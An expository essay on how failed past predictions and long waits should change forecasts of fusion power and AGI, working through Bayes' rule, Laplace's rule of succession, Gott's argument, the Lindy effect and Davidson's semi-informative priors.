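# How failed past predictions should change forecasts of long-promised technologies

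## Missed predictions and why they might matter

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, merges light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Physicists have worked since the 1950s towards power plants that would run on it, but none exists yet. The long wait has led to a joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* traces the saying in print to *Business Week* in 1990, where the physicist Robert L. Park quoted it and added that fusion now seemed 60 years away. The idea is older than that. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* describes an unsuccessful search for its origin, which found one researcher's account from the 1960s, when the expected wait was 50 years, and a 1986 conference panel that estimated 25 to 30 years.

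In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), who has spent 60 years around plasma physics, recalls that when fusion research programs were 10 years old, a reactor was expected to be 10 years away. After 20 years it was expected to take another 20, and after 30 years another 30. He thinks a commercially viable reactor could now be more than 50 years away.

People make a similar complaint about artificial intelligence. Several AI companies say they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, software that matches humans across all kinds of mental work. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) collected such statements from the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and suggested that "a few years" is convenient because it is soon enough to tempt an audience but far enough away that most people will have forgotten the promise by the time it falls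 due.

A record like this should lower confidence in the next forecast, because anyone who ignores it will believe the same promise every decade. But it shouldn't be decisive, since that reasoning would have ruled out electric rocket propulsion. According to Turchi, people used to tell the same joke about that technology being 30 years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

### Non-arrival and missed predictions

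The joke combines two distinct facts. One is that nobody has a fusion power plant after some seventy years of work. This is *non-arrival*, which means that a technology does not yet exist after a given time or effort. The other is that people have made *missed predictions*, which are claims that a technology would exist by some year, where the year passed without it. For example, OODA Loop's *Fusion forever the energy of tomorrow* recounts that in 1971 the physicist Richard Post published a chart, with some hedging, that showed fusion supplying the grid on a commercial scale by 1990.

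If a long-promised technology still doesn't exist, that is evidence that it is hard to build. If fusion plants were easy to build, for example, somebody would probably have built one by now. The missed predictions are separate evidence about how much to trust the next date given by the people who made them.

A reason to distrust forecasters and a reason to think a technology is hard to build can each exist without the other. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when most people say the field of AI began. Once a year, this person learns how much research effort and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI still does not exist. They never hear a forecast, so they have no missed predictions to hold against forecasters, but they still have a reason to think that AGI is harder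 to build than it might have been.

Student theses illustrate the opposite case. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were nearing the end of an honours thesis to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand it in. Fewer than a third met that date, and fewer than half met even the date they had given on the assumption that everything would go as badly as it could. Yet 33 of the 37 handed in a thesis before the researchers closed their records two semesters later. Those 33 had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from the missed dates that the students could not write a thesis.

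Students who predicted that they would finish their theses later tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so multiplying every prediction by about 1.6 would have worked well on average. But everybody already knows that students can write theses, while nobody knows that a commercial fusion plant or AGI can be built, so the fact that those technologies haven't arrived should change forecasts more.

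Tallying missed predictions also risks counting the same fact many times. If ten physicists had all said in 1971 that fusion would arrive by 1990, its failure to arrive would have meant ten missed predictions but only one non-arrival. A long list of failed forecasts can show that a whole community was overconfident, but each failure on the list is not a separate discovery about plasma.

The distinction also matters for the charge against AI. Older AI forecasts reached their deadlines and failed, but two recent ones have not reached theirs as of October 2026. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected models to gradually become better than people at almost everything "over the next two or three years", which runs to early 2027 or 2028. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told Donald Trump that AGI would come during his new term, which ends in January 2029. Axios had caught the industry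 talking in much the same way as it had two years earlier, which is a reason for suspicion but not yet a failed prediction.

### Prior, posterior and hazard rate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work evidence of this kind into a forecast. A forecaster begins with a probability, the *prior*, and ends with another one, the *posterior*, after taking a piece of evidence into account. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

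P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

We multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability of seeing this evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose AGI is either fairly easy or hard to develop. If it is fairly easy, there was a 25% chance that it would still not exist in 2020. If it is hard, the chance was 50%. (Davidson uses the same percentages to illustrate this step.) A forecaster who starts with even odds gets 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for "easy" and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "hard". Dividing each by their sum, 0.375, gives a posterior of one third for "easy" and two thirds for "hard". Decades without AGI have moved this forecaster moderately, from even odds to two to one in favor of "hard".

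The result depends on how unlikely a wait this long was under the "easy" hypothesis. If the hypothesis had implied only a 1% chance of such a wait, the same non-arrival would have cut its probability from 50% to about 2%. Non-arrival counts most against views on which the technology should almost certainly have appeared already, and very little against views on which a long wait was likely from the start.

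A missed prediction does not always add to the evidence from a technology's non-arrival. Suppose the leaders of a field would promise success within 20 years whether the problem was easy or hard, because promises attract money. The promise is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so once the forecaster has counted the non-arrival, the promise's failure adds nothing about the difficulty of the technology. It does make the leaders' next promise less credible. But if their dates were usually informative, as the students' dates were, a miss is a sign that the work ran into trouble that informed people had not foreseen.

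"Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a piece of evidence, and writers on this subject sometimes use them loosely. Davidson calls his final result a prior because readers can update it with other information, but he notes that it is also technically a posterior, since it already accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a technology arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose the hazard rate for some invention is always one in thirty. Then the average remaining wait is 30 years today, and it will still be 30 years half a century from now if the invention has not arrived. A forecaster who answered "about 30 years" every time would be right every time. The joke's "always" would still be wrong, because the chance of waiting more than 60 years would be only about 13%.

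Repeatedly forecasting that a technology is the same number of years away is a bad sign when the forecaster claims to be working through a schedule, though it does not by itself prove incompetence. Somebody who believed in 1990 that fusion needed 30 more years of known engineering steps should have said 20 years in 2000, or explained why the answer was still 30.

### The outside view and the inside view

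Bayes' rule requires a prior but does not supply one. Forecasters often take it from a *reference class*, the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate. This approach is called the *outside view*. The *inside view* uses details of the case itself, such as the plan, the remaining obstacles, and how long each obstacle should take to overcome.

The terms come from work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. Their 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Their best-known illustration, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, concerns a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel in 1976. After about a year of work, Kahneman asked everybody to write down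 how long a complete draft would take. The answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought that their own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

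The expert already had this information, but nobody used it in their estimates until Kahneman asked for it. It included a failure rate and a delay, which support different conclusions. The delay was enough to discredit the team's predicted dates, and the project ended up taking three to five times as long as they had expected. The failure rate was a reason to doubt that the curriculum would ever be finished, but a much weaker one, since more than half of the comparable teams had eventually finished theirs.

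Forecasters of fusion and AGI have nothing as convenient as the expert's memory. Buehler and colleagues note that even in everyday planning, people struggle to say which of their past experiences are similar. For a technology that nobody has built, the comparison class might be large engineering projects, ambitious goals of established sciences, or everything anyone has ever called 30 years away, and these will give different base rates. The last class is biased, because anyone who assembles it from current jokes about technologies being 30 years away will find only those that have not arrived. Electric propulsion once belonged to it, but people presumably stopped telling the joke when the engines flew.

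Forecasters have also stretched the term "outside view" well beyond its original meaning. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) found people using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and suspicion of claims that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved reference classes, and he recommended dropping the phrase. A reviewer on the same forum objected that a misused term can still mark a useful distinction, and that it would be enough to ask people what they mean by it. That seems right, but Kokotajlo's distinction between reference classes and analogies matters a great deal for comparing fusion with AI. A reference class should have a decent sample size and closely similar members, and anything looser is an analogy. The argument that AGI will slip because fusion kept slipping is therefore an analogy based on one case.

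### What would count as arrival

Whether a prediction about fusion has failed depends on its stated goal, and "fusion" can refer to at least three. The most modest is scientific energy gain, or Q. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) defines it as the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel from outside. A Q above 1 is scientific breakeven. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed breakeven on 5 December 2022 with a Q of 1.5 and reached 4.13 in April 2025, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). Only one machine in the world had passed breakeven as of *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

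"Net fusion energy" in this sense differs from net electricity because scientific gain leaves out the electricity that the lasers or magnets draw and the losses in turning heat into power. A plant produces net electricity only when it has some left over for the grid after running itself. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant probably needs a Q of at least 20 if it holds the fuel with magnets, and at least 100 if it compresses the fuel with lasers. Nobody has yet generated any electricity from fusion, as NDTV's *India's Big Ambition* reports.

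A commercial plant is a further step, because it has to run reliably and sell its power at a price buyers will pay. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of several equally important conditions, alongside cost and public acceptance.

It is easy to confuse one goal with another. India's atomic energy chief announced a demonstration plant that would deliver 100 to 150 megawatts of net electricity by 2040 to 2042, and NDTV described this as a target for commercial fusion energy. The date of a milestone can also depend on how a technical word is defined. The National Ignition Facility achieved "ignition" in August 2021 if the word means that the fuel began to heat itself and the burn began to spread, but in December 2022 by the definition of the US National Academies, which requires more fusion energy out than laser energy in. A forecaster who said "30 years" in 1990 was about two years too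 early if the goal was scientific breakeven, but the error is still growing if the goal was a power plant.

Some forecasts make conflicting claims about the same goal, and time can settle the disagreement. The fusion company Helion aims to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, while Alain Bécoulet of the international fusion project ITER says that no fusion plant will connect to the grid in the next five to ten years, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”* relays from the *Financial Times*.

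AI has no agreed numerical measure equivalent to Q. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A collection of specialised programs would qualify if together they covered those tasks. Axios quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose definition requires a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" and does not mention cost. Amodei's phrase, "better than us at almost everything", requires more than human-level ability but allows exceptions. Axios also notes that many in the industry use "AGI" for matching human capacity and "superintelligence" for exceeding it, but that not everyone agrees on these meanings.

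From here on, AGI means software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. This definition combines capability and cost in a single milestone, whereas fusion researchers separate a laboratory result from a commercial plant. A system that could do everything a person can, at ten times the wage, would therefore satisfy Hassabis's definition but would not fulfill a prediction of AGI in Davidson's sense.

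## The rule of succession: estimating from a run of failures

Once a forecaster has defined what would count as a technology's arrival, they can turn the years without it into a probability using the *rule of succession*, a formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n+2) chance of success. Simply dividing successes by attempts would always give zero for a technology that nobody has built, but three failed years don't prove that the fourth will fail too.

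Laplace's own example used an unbroken run of successes. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history, with a sunrise on every one, and put the odds of another sunrise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the arguments over the formula, thinks Laplace has perhaps received more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote. His critics often left out his next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises. The calculation was only for someone who knows nothing but the record. Davidson's imaginary recluse, who learns every year that AGI still does not exist, is in nearly the same position.

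### Deriving the rule

Suppose every attempt, or *trial*, has the same chance of success, p, and we have no idea what p is. Laplace expressed this ignorance with a *uniform prior*, under which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. The average value of p is then one half.

Now n trials fail in a row. If the chance of success is p, the probability of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by this amount. High values lose almost everything. After ten failures, p = 0.5 keeps about a thousandth of its original weight, while p = 0.05 keeps about 60%. The new weights have to add up to one, and since the area under the curve (1 − p)ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(n+1), the posterior density is (n+1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

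(n+1) × ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n+1) × 1/((n+1)(n+2)) = 1/(n+2).

The result is easier to remember if we imagine that, before the real trials began, we had already seen two *virtual observations*, one success and one failure. After n real failures there are n+2 observations, one of which is a success, and the formula is the share of successes.

Forecasters usually want the chance of success over several trials. The chance that the next one fails is (n+1)/(n+2). If it does fail, there are now n+1 failures, so the chance that the following one also fails is (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

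chance of no success in the next m trials = (n+1)/(n+m+1).

After ten failures, for example, there is an even chance that the next eleven trials will all fail.

### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson applies the rule to AGI, mostly to show what is wrong with it. He counts each calendar year from 1956 as a trial, which gives 64 failures by 2020. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of no success in the next 16 years is 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

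The rule of succession gives absurd answers for 1956, when AI research began. With no failures yet, the chance of no success in m trials is 1/(m+1), so a forecaster using the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects would have given much lower odds. Davidson points out that the error carries over to later forecasts. Under the rule, the observed failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but the difficulty of such projects was a reason for doubt before anyone had failed. He proposes lowering the starting odds, which the next section covers.

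The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. If each trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five, and the chance of AGI in that decade falls from 91% to 83%. If each trial lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. These estimates differ only because the rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, which is a far more optimistic assumption for a month than for two years.

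This second problem mostly affects young technologies. By 2020, 64 years of failures had almost eliminated the effect of the different starting assumptions, so the choice of trial length hardly matters. Two-year trials give a 19.5% chance of AGI by 2036, and monthly trials give 20.0%.

### A rule that does not depend on the unit

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), written for the research group Epoch, removes the rule's dependence on the unit of time. In its example, two seismologists have monitored a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. One treats a decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Dividing the decade into N equal trials gives (N+1)/(2N+1), which approaches one half as N grows.

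The same step works for any period. Divide the T years already waited into N equal trials. The next t years then contain N × t/T trials of the same length, and the formula for a run of failures gives

(N+1)/(N + N × t/T + 1).

As the trials become shorter and N grows without limit, this approaches T/(T+t). So the chance of success within the next t years is

t/(T+t).

This is the *time-invariant rule*. Only the ratio of t to T matters, so the result is the same whether a forecaster measures them in months or decades. For AGI in 2020, the rule gives a 16/(64+16) = 20% chance of arrival by 2036.

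Sevilla and Erdil first tried a more principled route. They assumed that successes arrive at an unknown constant rate, and looked for a prior over that rate that doesn't depend on the unit of time. The only such prior is a density proportional to 1 divided by the rate. It works well for things that have already happened at least once, such as large earthquakes in Chile. It fails for something that has never happened, because it puts so much weight on rates close to zero that the formula gives no chance of success at any future time. They therefore add one virtual success, which brings back t/(T+t). They do this for convenience, and have no evidence that it is justified for a technology.

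The chance of success reaches one half when t equals T, so the median remaining wait always equals the time already waited. In 2020, the rule therefore gave even odds of AGI by 2084. It also gave a 10% chance of arrival within about seven years and a 90% chance within 576 years. The average wait is infinite because the chance of extremely long waits shrinks so slowly.

Turchi remembered three predicted waits for fusion, each as long as the research had already lasted. These are exactly the medians that the time-invariant rule gives, so a forecaster who knew only how long people had been trying could have honestly made all three predictions.

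The repair does not fix the excessive optimism at the start. After people have pursued a technology for one year, its chance of arriving within the next ten years is still 10/11, or 91%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this, and warn that when there is good reason to expect a long wait, the rule is safe only after a period of observation long enough to outweigh that reason. For AGI, 64 years is not long enough to outweigh a reason to expect a wait of centuries.

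### Gott's argument from a random moment

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula without using trials. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall during the middle half of its existence. It would last another 24 years if a quarter of its lifetime had passed, and another two years and eight months if three quarters had. He predicted that its remaining life would fall between those limits, and the Wall came down 20 years later. He published the method in *Nature* in 1993.

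The general form of Gott's argument gives a probability of 1/(1+Y) that something will last for at least another Y times its present age. If T is its present age and t is the further time, Y is t/T and the probability is T/(T+t), as in the time-invariant rule. When we apply this to a technology, we are estimating how long the wait for it will last.

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that the argument is valid only for a visitor who does not know how old the Wall is. Such a visitor can reasonably treat every division of its lifetime into past and future as equally likely. But Gott knew that the Wall was eight years old. That fact rules out total lifetimes shorter than eight years and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The forecast then depends entirely on what the visitor already believed about how long such walls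 last. To get Gott's numbers, the prior density has to fall in proportion to the inverse square of the lifetime, which makes sense only for somebody who knows of no natural time scale for the object.

Caves tries the formula on a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, because people know roughly how long humans live. It gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

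Gott tested his method on the 44 plays running on Broadway the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. But those intervals are wide, with predicted remaining lifetimes from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. Caves notes that for *Nature* itself, then 123 years old, the interval was about 3 to 4,800 years, and that anyone could be right with a range like that.

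Broadway may also be an unusually favorable test for Gott's formula. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* reports that, beyond the peak and excluding a few very long-running shows, the number of plays with a given run length falls roughly as the 1.7th power of the length. This is close to the square that the formula requires. The test therefore supports using the formula for plays and for anything else with a similar distribution of lifetimes, but it does not show whether long-promised technologies have such a distribution.

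Caves's objection is weaker for AGI than for the woman at her birthday party, because we have data on how long people live but not on how long it takes to invent AGI. The objection still applies wherever we know something about timing. If a fusion plant takes ten years to build and nobody has started one, the chance of electricity from such a plant next year is practically zero, but the formula puts it above 1% after seventy years of waiting.

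### The Lindy effect

Outside physics, the same pattern is known as the *Lindy effect*. In Nassim Taleb's version, a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that "expected" is ambiguous here. If it refers to the average, the chance of reaching a given total lifetime has to fall with the square of that lifetime. If it refers to the median, the chance falls in simple proportion, so that one book in three lasts to three times its present age and one in four lasts to four times. Laplace's rule produces the median version.

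Taleb takes the effect as a sign that old things have become more robust. Ord shows that there is a less interesting explanation, using a radioactive sample whose half-life we do not know. Its atoms do not become more robust with age, because their chance of decaying each second is constant. But the longer we wait without seeing a decay, the more evidence we have that the isotope decays slowly, and the longer we should expect to keep waiting.

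The same reasoning applies to a long wait for AGI under Laplace's rule. The forecaster assumes that the hazard rate has been constant since 1956, and each year without AGI makes it more likely that this rate was low all along. For the expected wait to keep growing, the forecaster has to give some probability to arbitrarily low rates. If they are certain that the rate is at least 1% a year, their expected remaining wait can never exceed 100 years, however long the failures continue.

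The effect can persist even if the hazard rate rises. Ord finds that if the rate grows as a power of time, and only its scale is unknown, a longer wait so far still suggests a longer wait to come. If the rate grows in proportion to time, his formula puts the median remaining wait at about 41% of the time already waited, once that time is long enough. A forecaster who thinks AI research becomes steadily more likely to succeed could therefore use the same 64 failed years to predict AGI in 2046 instead of 2084.

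The main weakness of the Lindy effect is that its forecasts can be right on average and still bad. Ord demonstrates this with human lifespans. Suppose that in every year of every person's life, we guess that they will live as long again as they already have. Half of these guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of deaths. But they will be decades too low for small children and decades too high for eighty-year-olds. The estimate may be the best available when age is the only relevant thing we know, but a life table is much more accurate.

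### How quickly to give up, and whether to allow for "never"

The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, is another way to represent ignorance. It puts more weight than Laplace's uniform prior on values of p near 0 and 1, which reflects the idea that many things are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It amounts to starting with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so a run of real failures lowers the estimate faster. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(2n+2).

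For AGI in 2020, the Jeffreys prior gives a 1/130 chance for the next year, about half of Laplace's figure, and lowers Davidson's estimate for AGI by 2036 from 20% to 11%. It still gives an unrealistically high chance of early success, with 50% in the first year and 82% in the first ten. Both priors are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but their estimates differ by almost a factor of two, and we can't use the record of failures to choose between them.

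Neither prior allows for a technology that never arrives. Laplace spread his probability smoothly over infinitely many values of p, so p = 0 received none, and no number of failures can raise a probability of zero. In the equivalent result for the sun, described in *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), the chance of another sunrise after 10,000 is 0.9999, but the chance that the sun will rise forever is still zero. Augustus De Morgan, the Victorian logician who promoted Laplace's work in England, also held that no finite experience could make a claim about all future time probable.

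The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative to Laplace's rule in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) recovered it from obscurity in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, after finding an error in its original presentation. Haldane gave half of his prior to a universal law and, like Laplace, spread the rest evenly over the possible success rates. For a technology, the law would be "this never succeeds". A run of n failures is certain if the law is true and has probability 1/(n+1) under the uniform prior if it is false. The failures therefore multiply the odds in favor of "never" by n+1, which raises its probability from 1/2 to (n+1)/(n+2). The probability that "never" is false and the next trial succeeds is 1/(n+2)².

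Applied in 2020, Haldane's rule gives a 98.5% chance that AGI will never exist and a 0.3% chance that it will exist by 2036. Even a forecaster who initially put the chance of "never" at 10% would end up at 88%.

These numbers are extreme because the only alternative to "never" was a uniform prior that had given AGI a 91% chance of arriving by 1966, so they aren't a serious case against AGI. Almost any other hypothesis would fit the failures better than that prior. Suppose a forecaster had instead thought that AGI, if possible at all, had a 50% chance of taking more than 64 years. After 64 years of failure, a 10% probability of "never" would have risen to about 18%. It's sensible to give "never" some probability, but how much the failures should raise it depends on how soon we expected success if success was possible.

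(Haldane's rule is different from the *Haldane prior*, which has no virtual observations at all. After any run of failures, the Haldane prior gives a zero chance of success, which is the result that Laplace was trying to avoid.)

### The assumptions behind the rule

Critics have attacked Laplace's rule for more than two centuries, and according to Zabell they have concentrated on two assumptions. One is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we know nothing to separate them. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether somebody who knows no Arabic should give even odds to every statement in Arabic. Defenders usually replied that such examples violate the condition of total ignorance. Zabell thinks this defense fails, because anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. The calculation for 1956 went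 wrong for the same reason, since anyone who understood what AGI meant already knew enough to reject a 50% chance in the first year.

The other disputed assumption is that events are like balls drawn from an urn whose contents never change. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old counterexample in which Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. The rule gets the comparison backwards because it ignores how the risk of death changes with age.

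In 1924 the English logician W. E. Johnson stated the assumption that the urn represented, which is that we consider every ordering of the same successes and failures equally probable. Trials that meet this condition are called *exchangeable*, and no urn is necessary. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later proved that somebody who considers an endless series of trials exchangeable will, after enough of them, expect future successes to be about as frequent as past ones, almost regardless of their prior. He did not derive a unique number like 1/(n+2), and Zabell regards the lack of one as part of the correct answer.

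Survival fails Johnson's test, and AI research probably does too. A forecaster who treats the years of AI research as exchangeable has to believe that a breakthrough was as likely in 1960, with a handful of researchers and primitive computers, as in 2020. A forecaster who doubts this can keep the rule's mathematics but count units of research effort as trials instead of years, or can drop the assumption that the chance of success is constant and specify how it has changed.

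## Choosing the starting odds and deciding what counts as an attempt

Davidson keeps the mathematics of Laplace's rule but lets forecasters lower the starting odds and measure attempts by research effort instead of years. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior* because the forecaster uses general knowledge about how long ambitious research takes but no knowledge of how AI systems work or what they can already do.

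Anyone using his method has to choose four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has failed. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how fast failures lower the estimate, and fewer means faster.
- The *start date* is the year from which failures count. Failures before it should tell us very little about the chance of success after it.
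- The *trial* is the unit that counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a 1% increase in research effort.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes. One in N of the virtual observations is then a success, so there must be vN of them altogether. After n real failures, v out of vN + n observations are successes, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

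v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's 1/(n+2). In the general formula's denominator, N is how hard the problem looked at the start, and n/v is how much harder it looks because of the failures.

### What 64 failures teach

The table applies the formula to the 64 calendar years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, assuming one virtual success. That assumption gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability is easy to convert into an expected wait.

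| First-trial probability | Median wait expected in 1956 | Chance of 64 failures, as seen in 1956 | Chance of success in the next year, as seen in 2020 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 1.5% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 43% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 82% | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 94% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Failure lowers a small starting estimate proportionally less than a large one. After 64 years of failure, somebody who started at 1/2 has to divide their estimate by 33, while somebody who started at 1/1000 lowers it by only 6%, because they always thought that such a long run of failure was very likely.

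This undermines the common argument that AGI must be very unlikely to happen soon because people have tried for so long. The failures do rule out great optimism, because the formula never puts the chance of success on the next trial above v/n, which is 1/64 here, however high the starting odds. But they hardly affect the forecast of someone who was already pessimistic. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must either have expected, before the field existed, that it would probably take many centuries, or have some other evidence. Davidson considers this one of the main lessons of his report.

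### How fast to learn, and from when

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking what size of update seems reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 years of failed research lower the estimate to 1/600. He finds this change much too large, since 50 failures would not be very surprising. With 10 virtual successes, even 100 years of failure lower the estimate only to 1/110. He finds this change too small, because 100 failures in a row would have only about a 37% chance of happening if the annual chance of success really were 1/100. With one virtual success, the estimate after 100 failures is 1/200. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

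The more confident the forecaster is at the start about how hard the problem is, the more virtual successes they should use. Davidson credits two reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with connecting this to reference classes. The forecaster should use many virtual successes if AGI clearly belongs to one class of problems that were all about equally hard, and few if it loosely resembles several classes that differ a lot in difficulty. AGI seems closer to the second case, but the choice makes little difference at a first-trial probability of 1/300. Going from one virtual success to half of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

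The start date could matter more. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but somebody could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilization began. If the count starts in 5000 BC, there are about 7,000 failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2% for any reasonable first-trial probability.

That calculation gives ancient and modern years equal weight. Davidson instead gives less weight to years in which the world had fewer people, slower economic growth or slower technological progress, using growth in French GDP per person as a proxy for technological progress. Depending on the measure, the seven millennia before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about a 3% chance by 2036. Even with Laplace's starting odds of 1/2, the chance is 5% to 7%. So extending the record back to antiquity still does not justify a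 forecast close to zero.

A forecaster could also start counting attempts later, such as in 2000. Around then, a billion dollars could first buy machines with roughly the computing power of a human brain, according to one estimate of how much computing the brain does. If earlier attempts had no real chance, their failure is little evidence about later ones. Starting the count in 2000 changes the forecast more when the first-trial probability is higher. It raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8% if that probability is 1/300, and from 12% to 19% if it is 1/50.

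### Four reference classes for the starting odds

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input and is the hardest to choose. Davidson bases it on four reference classes. For each one, he asks what chance of success over some period would be reasonable, then calculates the implied chance for a single year.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
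|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
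| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For ambitious technologies, he lists 11 successes in science and engineering, with a median completion time of 75 years. That median alone would imply a first-trial probability of about 1/76. But the list leaves out fields that failed, so he conservatively assumes a field has only a 25% chance of succeeding within 100 years, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/300. His lower bound of 1/3000 implies about a 3% chance over the same period. He argues that going lower would be unreasonable for a goal that most experts consider feasible and that well-funded organizations are explicitly pursuing.

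The odds for AGI should be consistent with the odds for other technologies that were under development in 2020. If AGI gets decent odds just because a scientific field is working on it, other inventions deserve decent odds for the same reason. Davidson supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we should expect several of them within a decade, which seems too many. He puts the expected number below 0.5 and derives his ceiling of 1/100 from this, though he has very little confidence in the exact numbers.

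Davidson's third class quantifies a common objection to AGI, that its effects would be too large to be plausible. He assumes that history contains two developments with effects on that scale, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its probability should be lower than the probability of any such development, which gives the ceiling of 1/130. He admits that the true number of comparable developments is very small and may be zero.

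The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from a study of how long they took to resolve. It is based on the best data of the four, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He weighs these constraints by judgment rather than with a formula, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central estimate of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He says that someone else could reasonably read each class differently by a factor of three or more, and he considers all four arguments fairly weak. Even if we accept them, they exclude only values below 1/3000 and above roughly 1/100, so the forecast for 2036 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 9%.

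Other reference classes would give different starting odds. Davidson's reviewers suggested hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Of these ambitions, only flying to the moon has been achieved, so a forecaster who thought AGI belonged with them would start with much lower odds.

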